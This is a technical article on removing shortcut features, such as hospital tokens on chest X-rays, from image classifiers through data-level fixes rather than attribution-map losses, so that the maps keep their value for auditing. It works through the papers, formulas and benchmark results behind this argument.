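# Fixing shortcuts through training data instead of attribution losses, so that attribution maps can still be used for auditing

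## Shortcuts, attribution maps and the argument for leaving the maps out of training

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in the intended task. Chest X-rays are a well-known example. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient, in the corner of the picture, and different hospitals use different tokens. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, a network that recognises the token can predict pneumonia fairly well from the token alone. Its predictions get worse at a hospital with different tokens and patients.

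Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this situation with 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Because of this difference, ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. (AUC is the probability that a ranking puts a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia; guessing gives 0.5.) A neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On images from the third system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815. A good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the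 two hospitals apart.

The evidence that the pneumonia network used the metal token is less direct. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heatmaps of that network highlighted the token, but the pneumonia network's use of it is inferred from the prevalence figures. The token was also not the only cue. They divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

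Other medical datasets have the same problem. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 detection, and the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which a classifier can detect in place of the collapse. The features that the intended task depends on, such as the appearance of the lung itself, are called core features.

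### Two repairs for the X-ray classifier

To discourage the pneumonia network from relying on the token, a developer can change the loss, the number that training minimizes. She annotates each training image with a mask, which marks parts of the input as relevant or irrelevant and in this case covers the token. During training she computes an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the prediction, and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the token's pixels score high. This penalty is called an attribution loss.

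Or she can leave the loss as it is and use a data-level fix, changing the training images so that the token no longer helps to predict the label. She might cover the token, crop each image to the lungs, or resample the patients until pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. Zech and colleagues tried resampling to test what caused the problem. When they drew 20,000 patients so that 9.9% of the Mount Sinai cases and 0.1% of the NIH cases had pneumonia, the network scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. With 5% at each hospital, it scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the direction of the change fits the explanation that the first network relied on the difference between the hospitals.

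Cropping, unlike resampling, needs masks, which take work to make. *Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* (2020) describes a COVID-19 classifier for which a radiologist outlined the lungs by hand in 900 images so that a second network could learn to outline the rest. The dispute is therefore about where information about the relevant parts of an image enters training, not whether people should mark those parts. It is also about what is left for an auditor, who has to check whether the finished model still relies on the token. One obvious tool for this is the attribution map.

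### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight gives that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, so they take the derivative of its class score $S_c$ at the image in question:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

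A high value on the token means that a slight change in the token's brightness in that particular image would noticeably change the pneumonia score.

That locality causes trouble, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output plainly depends on $x$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

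$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

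Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network, the kind of image network in which each layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, with feature maps $A^k$. They average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map to get a weight, and then add up the feature maps with those weights:

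$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for some common networks. On an X-ray, it could show that the upper corner mattered but not whether the token or the letters beside it did.

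Occlusion measures how much each region of an image affects a network's output, without using derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability shows that the covered region mattered. In one of their pictures, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changes the prediction to "tennis ball". In another, writing on the side of a car activates the strongest feature map in a late layer, but the classifier's output is most sensitive to the wheel, so the region that activates a feature map can differ from the one that most affects the output. Occlusion requires running the network once for every position of the square.

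### A loss that penalises the map

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the input gradient into a training signal. Their loss for $N$ examples with $D$ features and $K$ classes is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

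The first sum is cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, which Ross and colleagues label "right answers". Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The middle sum, "right reasons", is the input-gradient penalty. $A$ is the mask, with $A_{nd}=1$ where an annotator has declared feature $d$ irrelevant in example $n$; on the X-rays these would be the token's pixels. The penalty squares the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each masked pixel and adds up the results. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of this penalty. In most of their experiments they set it to 1000, which gave the first two terms similar magnitudes. The last sum is a standard penalty on large parameters $\theta$.

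"Right for the Right Reasons" shrinks gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, and they may rightly be small when the model is far from any decision boundary.

They expected this to work because, if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, making them agree with expert knowledge should make the model's behaviour agree with it too. They thought the input gradient was faithful in this sense, since it is by construction the best linear approximation of the model around an input. They also listed its weaknesses: it can be zero far from the decision boundary, and it captures the everyday idea of salience less well than other methods do.

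Researchers who proposed attribution losses had objections to changing the inputs instead. Perturbing the irrelevant features during training requires rules that differ from one domain to the next. Deleting those features requires an exact mask, and people draw masks imprecisely. If the mask for a token in a chest image overlaps the edge of a lung, blacking out the masked pixels destroys medical evidence, while a soft penalty only discourages the model from using it. Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), adds a more general motive, illustrated with a borrowed parable. A father points out sports cars from a motorway bridge until his son says he understands. The boy then points to an old red Beetle, because all the sports cars had been red. Labelled examples leave such ambiguities open. People resolve them by giving each other reasons,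 and an attribution loss gives a model something like a reason.

The penalty worked on the problems built to test it. In one of them, Decoy MNIST, each image of a handwritten digit has a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch encodes the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. With the patches masked and the penalty switched on, test accuracy was about 96%, the level that the same architecture reaches on digits without patches.

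Developers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-back validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, that accuracy cannot separate a good model from a bad one. In their appendix, Ross and colleagues advise matching the sizes of the two loss terms instead. A hospital that trains on its own archive has this problem, because it has no token-free images to test on. It will be tempted to judge the model by its attribution map, but the training procedure has already optimized that map to look clean.

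### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Whether a clean map should reassure the hospital depends on the difference between *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness (which some papers call fidelity) as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For attribution maps, plausibility means agreement with what people expect the model to use, measured for example by the share of the total score that falls inside a human-drawn mask. An interpretation can have one property without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain each of a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation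 may be the worst case.

The most useful attribution map for an auditor is faithful to the model and implausible to an expert. A heatmap that highlights the metal token looks wrong to any radiologist, but it reveals that the model relies on a shortcut.

Researchers check faithfulness by damaging the image in the order that the map gives. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value, say 5% of the image at a time, and record when the prediction changes. Then they start afresh with the lowest-scoring pixels. If the map is faithful, the prediction should break early in the first run and survive for long in the second. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use a score of this type,

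$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction still stands after $i$ steps of removing the most relevant pixels, and 0 if not. $L_i$ is the same for the least relevant pixels. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the test produces half-erased images unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because the image is unusual and not because the missing pixels were important. Different methods also agree only weakly. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for an older gradient method.

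A heatmap can highlight a feature that has little effect on a model's output. In *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020), the researchers feared that their network was using letters printed on the images, so they copied the letters "L PA" from a healthy patient's X-ray onto a COVID-19 image. The heatmap marked "PA" as important evidence for the healthy class, but the probability of COVID-19 fell only from 99.94% to 99.91%. Probabilities this close to 100% can hide larger changes in the underlying score, but the log-odds also fell only slightly, from about 7.4 to 7.0. An auditor who saw only the heatmap would have raised an alarm over what the output test suggests is a small effect.

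### The argument for data-level fixes

The worry about attribution losses is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people optimize it directly. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it to training on explanations. Agreement between the attribution map and the mask is a proxy for a change in the model's behaviour, and training on the proxy can raise the agreement without changing the behaviour.

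As an invented example, suppose that 90% of ordinary networks that ignore the token have a clean map, as do 10% of those that rely on it. An auditor who starts with even odds and finds a clean map can be 90% confident that the network ignores the token. Now suppose that training has penalised the map, so that 98% of the networks that ignore the token have clean maps, as do 70% of those that still rely on it. Starting from the same even odds, an auditor who finds a clean map can be only 58% confident. The penalty may well have reduced the number of networks that rely on the token, but the auditor could not learn this from the map.

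Selvaraju and colleagues give a small example of fixing a shortcut by changing the training data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses with 250 photographs of each from an image search engine, and it scored 82% on a test set. Grad-CAM maps, which had played no part in the training, showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the pictures of doctors, and women in 93% of the pictures of nurses. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then scored 90% on a more balanced test set. Because the maps were never part of the loss, the researchers could still use them to inspect the retrained network.

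Anyone who recommends this procedure over an attribution loss relies on three premises:

1. A map that training has optimized is weaker evidence about the model than a map that training has left alone.
2. Data-level fixes change what the model uses, and they do so without optimizing the map.
3. A map that training has left alone is informative enough to audit with.

The recommendation depends on all three premises. If premise 1 is false, an attribution loss doesn't make the maps less useful for auditing. If premise 2 is false, the developer keeps the maps useful for auditing but releases a model that still relies on shortcuts. If premise 3 is false, the maps weren't useful for auditing in the first place.

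Testing premise 1 experimentally requires models whose reliance on a shortcut is known without using any map. Experimenters can plant a shortcut in the training data and break its link with the label at test time, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey patches. They can then compare models with equally clean maps and check whether those trained with an attribution loss lose more accuracy when the link breaks. If they do not, the premise fails in practice. The flat function above is also relevant, because it depends on $x$ but has a zero input gradient at $x=2$, so a gradient penalty at that point would be zero. This example does not establish how far trained networks can behave this way, or whether a held-out explainer, an attribution method not used in training, would detect it.

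Premise 2 combines an empirical claim with one that looks true by definition. The empirical claim needs behavioural tests, such as accuracy on images where the shortcut is random or on images that contain only the shortcut. The second claim can fail even though a data-level fix adds no attribution term to the loss. If a developer tries ten versions of the training set and keeps the one with the best-looking map, she has selected for the map, and some of the Goodhart effect returns.

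Detection trials are the relevant experiments for premise 3. Researchers train some models with a planted shortcut and some without, give the untouched maps to people who do not know which is which, and count both the shortcuts they find and the false alarms they raise. The results depend heavily on whether those people know what to look for. The doctor and nurse case supports the premise, though a bias in hairstyle is easy to recognise in a heatmap and counting the photographs would also have exposed it. The hospital study is a harder case. X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department were stored with inverted colours and carried distinctive text, and a network could separate them perfectly from X-rays from the inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours and the text only when they looked through the images by hand.

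## How changes to the training data remove a shortcut

Some data-level fixes edit the images so that the hospital token disappears or appears at random. Others keep the images unchanged but change how much weight each one gets in training. Each fix requires different information, so what the developer knows often determines which ones she can use.

### Masking and shuffling

The most direct edit is to paint over the shortcut. A developer who has a mask for the token can turn those pixels grey in every image, so that the token carries no information about the hospital. The painted area should have the same shape in every image, because if she paints over only the token itself, the network can still tell the hospitals apart by the token's outline.

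Another way to change the training data is to erase everything in an image except the relevant region. Dembinsky and colleagues add these foreground-only images to training, which gave them their clearest gains in accuracy on localized shortcuts. Erasing has a weakness that shows up on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. In 95% of the training images the background suits the bird, so the background is a shortcut. Researchers measure reliance on it by worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

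In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on images of birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey test images but 75.2% on images with backgrounds. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds reached 91.9% on images with backgrounds. Training without backgrounds does little to make a network insensitive to them, so a hospital that trains on masked X-rays should also mask every new patient's X-ray.

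Shuffling avoids this problem. The developer replaces the irrelevant region with the same region from another image, chosen at random from any class. The result still looks like an ordinary X-ray with a token, but the token is no longer linked to the diagnosis. If she chose the replacement from the same class, the link would stay as strong as before.

Both edits need masks. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) use masks to perturb irrelevant pixels during training, and they point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that software can make the masks if the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise, like a metal token.

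Masking does not help when the shortcut is a property of the relevant region itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles in which a mask already hides the surrounding tissue. The task is to tell early-stage follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Size is a shortcut because 80% of the growing follicles are large and 83% of the early ones are small. A network trained on these images scored 84.5% overall and 48.1% on its worst group.

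### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of a training image with the shortcut changed but the same label. If the shortcut is a hospital's token on an X-ray, the developer can make a counterfactual image by pasting another hospital's token over it. For example, she can replace the token on a Mount Sinai pneumonia patient's X-ray with the NIH's token and keep the pneumonia label.

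The developer cannot paste in a different follicle size, so she needs a model that generates images to change it. Delzer and Bender test a method of this kind, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped to devise. It starts from a network that already relies on the shortcut. An explainer, built on a generator of realistic images, makes a small change to each training image that flips the network's prediction. An expert then judges whether the image's true class has changed too. If it has, the network was responding to something relevant, and the developer discards the altered image. If not, the network was responding to something irrelevant, and the developer adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

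One of their datasets consists of photographs of faces with a watermark, which is usually bolder on smiling faces. For one unsmiling face, the explainer made the watermark bolder and left the mouth alone, and the network's prediction switched to "smiling". The altered photograph shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, which is rare in the training set. Altered photographs that fool the network thus provide the missing training images, and nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand.

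CFKD needs no masks or group labels, but it does need a generator that produces convincing images after training on the same biased data, and an expert with time to judge several altered images for each original. Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with a biased archive does not have. CFKD also required the most resources of the methods they compared, and the number of alterations multiplies when there are more than two classes.

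### CAIPI: a person reads the explanation, and the correction enters as data

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces CAIPI, a method that lets a person correct a model's explanations without including the explanations in the loss. CAIPI extends active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. In each round, CAIPI shows the person an example with the model's prediction and an explanation from LIME. LIME switches parts of the input on and off and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions to estimate which parts mattered.

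If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks the irrelevant parts. CAIPI turns each mark into a few new training examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. Each one copies the original example and its label, but the marked part is randomized, changed to a different value, or copied from another example of the same class. Copying from the same class does little against a shortcut that has one fixed value per class. The model then trains on the enlarged set.

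The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with the score $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, where $\phi_2$ is irrelevant. A support vector machine maximizes the margin between the classes. If two counterexamples with the same label, $\phi = (1,\, 0.2)$ and $\phi = (1,\, 0.9)$, both lie exactly on the margin, their scores must be equal, so $0.7\,w_2 = 0$ and therefore $w_2 = 0$. Counterexamples away from the margin have no influence, so in practice the method only approximates this result. An input-gradient penalty on $\phi_2$ would also push $w_2$ towards zero, because the gradient of a linear score with respect to its inputs is its weights.

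Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of fashion products. They added patches to the corners, as Ross and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. A small network scored 48% on the test set without correction and 82% with one counterexample for each training image. With more counterexamples, it scored higher than with the input-gradient penalty, which reached about 85%. The researchers knew where the patches were and randomised all of them, so nobody read an explanation. The experiment therefore supports converting corrections into training data, but it doesn't show whether a person would have found the patches.

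A second experiment used images that fit two rules at once, so the labels alone could not show which rule was meant. Counterexamples moved a support vector machine that favours few features towards the rule the researchers had chosen, but had little effect on a support vector machine without that preference. The same correction can therefore work for one model and fail for another.

CAIPI needs an explainer that shows the irrelevant part of an input and a person who can recognise it as irrelevant. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification* (2023) repeats Teso's warning that the explainer can be fragile and unfaithful. If it misses the shortcut, the person won't correct it. CAIPI can also leave a shortcut in place when the prediction is wrong, because the person then corrects only the label, even if the explanation reveals the cause of the error. *Making deep neural networks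 right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), a later account of the method, keeps this rule.

### Reweighting groups

Other methods leave the pixels unchanged. Suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and the token goes with pneumonia in 95% of cases. The label and the token divide the images into four groups. The developer gives each image in group $g$ the weight $w_g = n/(4n_g)$, where $n$ is the total number of images and $n_g$ is the number in group $g$.

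| Group | Images | Weight per image | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, token | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Pneumonia, no token | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Healthy, token | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Healthy, no token | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |

Before weighting, a network could guess "pneumonia" whenever it detected the token and be right on 950 of the 1,000 images. After weighting, the same rule is right on 500 of a weighted 1,000, which is no better than chance. The appearance of the lungs still predicts the label as well as before.

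To apply the weights, the developer can multiply each image's loss by its weight (upweighting) or sample every group equally often (upsampling), which is equivalent on average. She can also cut every group down to 25 images (subsetting), leaving 100 of her 1,000. All three methods require a group label for every training image, here the diagnosis and whether the token is present. A hospital's records may supply these labels for a token, but no one can label images for a shortcut that hasn't been noticed.

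Weighting the exceptions more heavily often fails on its own with a large network, which can memorise the training images. The loss on the exceptions then falls almost to zero, and even a weight of ten leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave near-perfect training accuracy in every group on three datasets, but worst-group accuracy on test images was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender.

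### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' answer, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $\hat P_g$ is the set of training images in group $g$. Group DRO changes only how much each image counts, so it is also a data-level fix.

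To train this way, the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes an image from some group, multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the image's loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales the weights. It then updates the network by an amount proportional to $q_g$. A group with a high loss gains weight until its loss comes down. Fixed weights cannot adjust to the losses during training, and Sagawa and colleagues show that for some non-convex losses no choice of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution.

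Group DRO also fails when the network memorises the training images. With the usual settings, it scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ordinary training. The researchers then raised the standard penalty on large parameters a thousandfold, which kept the network from fitting every image. With this penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training reached 37.8%. Because small groups are easier to overfit, the researchers also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant. In the X-ray example, this adds $C/5$ for a group of 25 and about $C/22$ for a group of 475. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

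### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs group labels for all the training images and a full training run for each setting. Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting, which needs far fewer group labels and much less computation. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then discards its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and fits a new one on a small set of images with the same number from each group.

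This works if the network has learned the core features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence of that on Waterbirds. Their ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on images with the backgrounds replaced by grey, so it could recognise the birds.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence in a pair contradicts the other, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. The figures for last-layer retraining come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the others come from Sagawa and colleagues.

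| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Fixed group weights | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

The comparison makes last-layer retraining look slightly better than it should on Waterbirds, because Kirichenko and colleagues' own ordinary network scored 74.9% there. Their method also used the validation images to fit the new layer, while the other methods used them only for tuning.

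Some earlier work suggested that retraining the last layer helps even on held-out images as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and found no improvement over ordinary training unless the held-out images were better balanced. Some variants improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out image by $\exp(-\gamma \hat p)$, apart from a correction for class size, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one with $\hat p = 0.95$. Most of the images that a token-reliant network gets badly wrong are those where the token misleads it, so the small groups get more weight. The method still needs some of these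 images. If the shortcut always appears with the same label, and never with the other, two of the four groups are empty and reweighting cannot help, so someone must edit, generate or collect images that break the link.

### When exceptions are rare

The smallest training group in CelebA has 1,387 images. Delzer and Bender tested a much harder case, closer to what a hospital might have, with 800 training images, including eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, including two in each rare group. They trained a network on each of several datasets and then tried to repair it with different methods. One dataset contains breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. When the colour matched the diagnosis in 98% of the images of each class, the unrepaired network's accuracy averaged 55.3% over the four groups. Last-layer retraining raised this to 63.2%, group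 DRO to 72.6% and CFKD to 78.7%.

CFKD had the best average in six of nine tests. It failed in a version of the tissue data with only one rare group, where the average stayed at 75.4% and the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining raised the average there to 81.8%. The comparison calls for caution because Bender helped devise CFKD and because, in most of the tests, last-layer retraining had only 32 images to work with, all of which the network had already trained on.

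RR-ClArC, the method with the second-best results, complicates the case against attribution losses. It penalises the gradient of the output along a direction inside the network that represents the shortcut, so it is closely related to the input-gradient penalty. It had a higher average than both group DRO and last-layer retraining in seven of the nine tests. A developer with eight exceptions per group may well get a better network from a gradient penalty than from reweighting.

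*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a few upweighted images cannot represent the variety within their group, and that groups shrink quickly when there are several shortcuts. If the 1,000 X-rays contained a second shortcut that also failed in 5% of cases, independently of the token, only about one of the 500 pneumonia images would break both shortcuts.

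Methods are still improving for cases where group labels are plentiful. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO and last-layer retraining on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. The methods in its main comparison had group labels for both training and validation, and the researchers selected each model by worst-group accuracy. A developer without group labels can try to infer them. Delzer and Bender did this by clustering images according to the unrepaired network's attribution maps, but in four of the nine tests the clusters were too poor to use.

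### Three routes by which optimization reaches a map

Whether these fixes leave the map untouched depends on what "untouched" means, because optimization can reach a map by three routes.

An attribution loss has a gradient through the attribution map, so training moves the network's parameters in whatever direction improves the map. Data-level fixes such as reweighting or shuffling provide no such gradient. The map still changes, but as a by-product of the network learning to predict the labels on different data.

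A clean map is weaker evidence when people have used maps to choose among models. In the previous section's invented example, 90% of the networks that ignore the token had clean maps, as did 10% of those that rely on it, so an auditor who saw a clean map could be 90% confident that the network ignored the token. Now suppose a developer trains ten networks on ten versions of the data and submits the one with the cleanest map. If none of the versions removed the shortcut and the maps vary independently, the chance of at least one clean map is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If all of them removed it, a clean map is nearly certain. An auditor who sees only the submitted network and its clean map can then be about 61% confident that it ignores the token. She would do much better if she could see all ten maps, because if the versions had failed, about nine of the ten would show the token.

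People tend to trust explanations, so this is a realistic worry. Teso and Kersting gave 17 students the record of a program learning to classify small images. The predictions were the same in all three versions of the record. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the program had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they did not.

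A developer could choose by worst-group accuracy instead, but with two validation images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. CFKD has no group labels, so Delzer and Bender decide when to stop training by the share of altered images on which the expert agrees that the class has changed. This share is a score for explanations, and because it was used to stop training, it is no longer an independent check on the finished network. An attribution map would be a better check, since nobody selected for it directly. CAIPI's loop ends when the model is "good enough", and a person who judges this by the explanations is selecting for them too.

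Dembinsky and colleagues use the outline of the object both to make foreground-only training images and to score attribution maps by how well they match it. This does little harm in their experiments, where the outlines are exact and they also test the networks' behaviour. A hospital that did the same with outlines of the lungs could be badly misled. A chest drain, which shows that a collapsed lung has been treated, can lie inside the outline, so masking would not remove it. If a network relied on the drain, its map would highlight an area inside the lungs and score highly. The auditor would do better to have someone else annotate the images, and to look at the highlighted regions as well as the score.

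Group reweighting and group DRO need no masks, so they avoid this problem as long as the group labels come from an independent source such as hospital records. If the labels come from clustered attribution maps and the auditor uses the same kind of map, both the fix and the audit will miss any shortcut that the maps fail to show.

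## What an input-gradient penalty does and does not constrain

An input-gradient penalty limits how steeply a chosen network output changes with the masked pixels, and only at the training images. An auditor wants to know how much the prediction would change if someone removed or replaced the hospital token, and that change can be large even when the gradient is small. In the examples below, $s$ is the shortcut, equal to 1 if the X-ray has the token and 0 if not, and $c$ is a core feature, such as the cloudiness of the lungs.

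### The choice of output

A two-class network ends in two numbers called logits, here $z_1$ for pneumonia and $z_0$ for healthy. The softmax function turns them into a probability, which depends only on the difference between them, the margin $m = z_1 - z_0$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)}}$$

Suppose $z_1 = 2s + c$ and $z_0 = -2s$. The margin is $4s + c$, so the token multiplies the odds of pneumonia by $e^4$, or about 55. The gradient of $z_1$ with respect to $s$ is 2, so a map of the pneumonia logit marks the token. Adding $-2s$ to both logits gives $z_1 = c$ and $z_0 = -4s$. The margin is still $4s + c$, so the new network makes the same prediction as the old one for every X-ray. But the gradient of $z_1$ with respect to $s$ is now 0, so the map of the pneumonia logit no longer marks the token.

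Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged. They list Grad-CAM and the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman among the methods that start from a single logit.

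If a developer penalises only the pneumonia logit, the shifted network satisfies the penalty while still relying on the token. Penalising both logits prevents this. Their gradients on $s$ must differ by 4 as long as the margin depends on the token in this way, so the sum of their squares is at least 8. The original network attains this minimum with gradients of 2 and −2.

The loss of Ross and colleagues also escapes the problem, because it penalises the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and these depend only on the margin. With two classes,

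$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-p)\frac{\partial m}{\partial s} - p\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s} = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}$$

The factor $1-2p$ is zero at $p = 0.5$. In the example, an X-ray with $s=0$ and $c=0$ has a probability of exactly 0.5, so it adds nothing to the penalty, even though pasting the token onto the X-ray would raise the probability to 0.98.

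Other outputs have weak spots elsewhere. The table gives the factor by which each output multiplies the gradient of the margin.

| Output | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| $\log p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $\log p + \log(1-p)$ | 0 | −0.8 | −0.98 |

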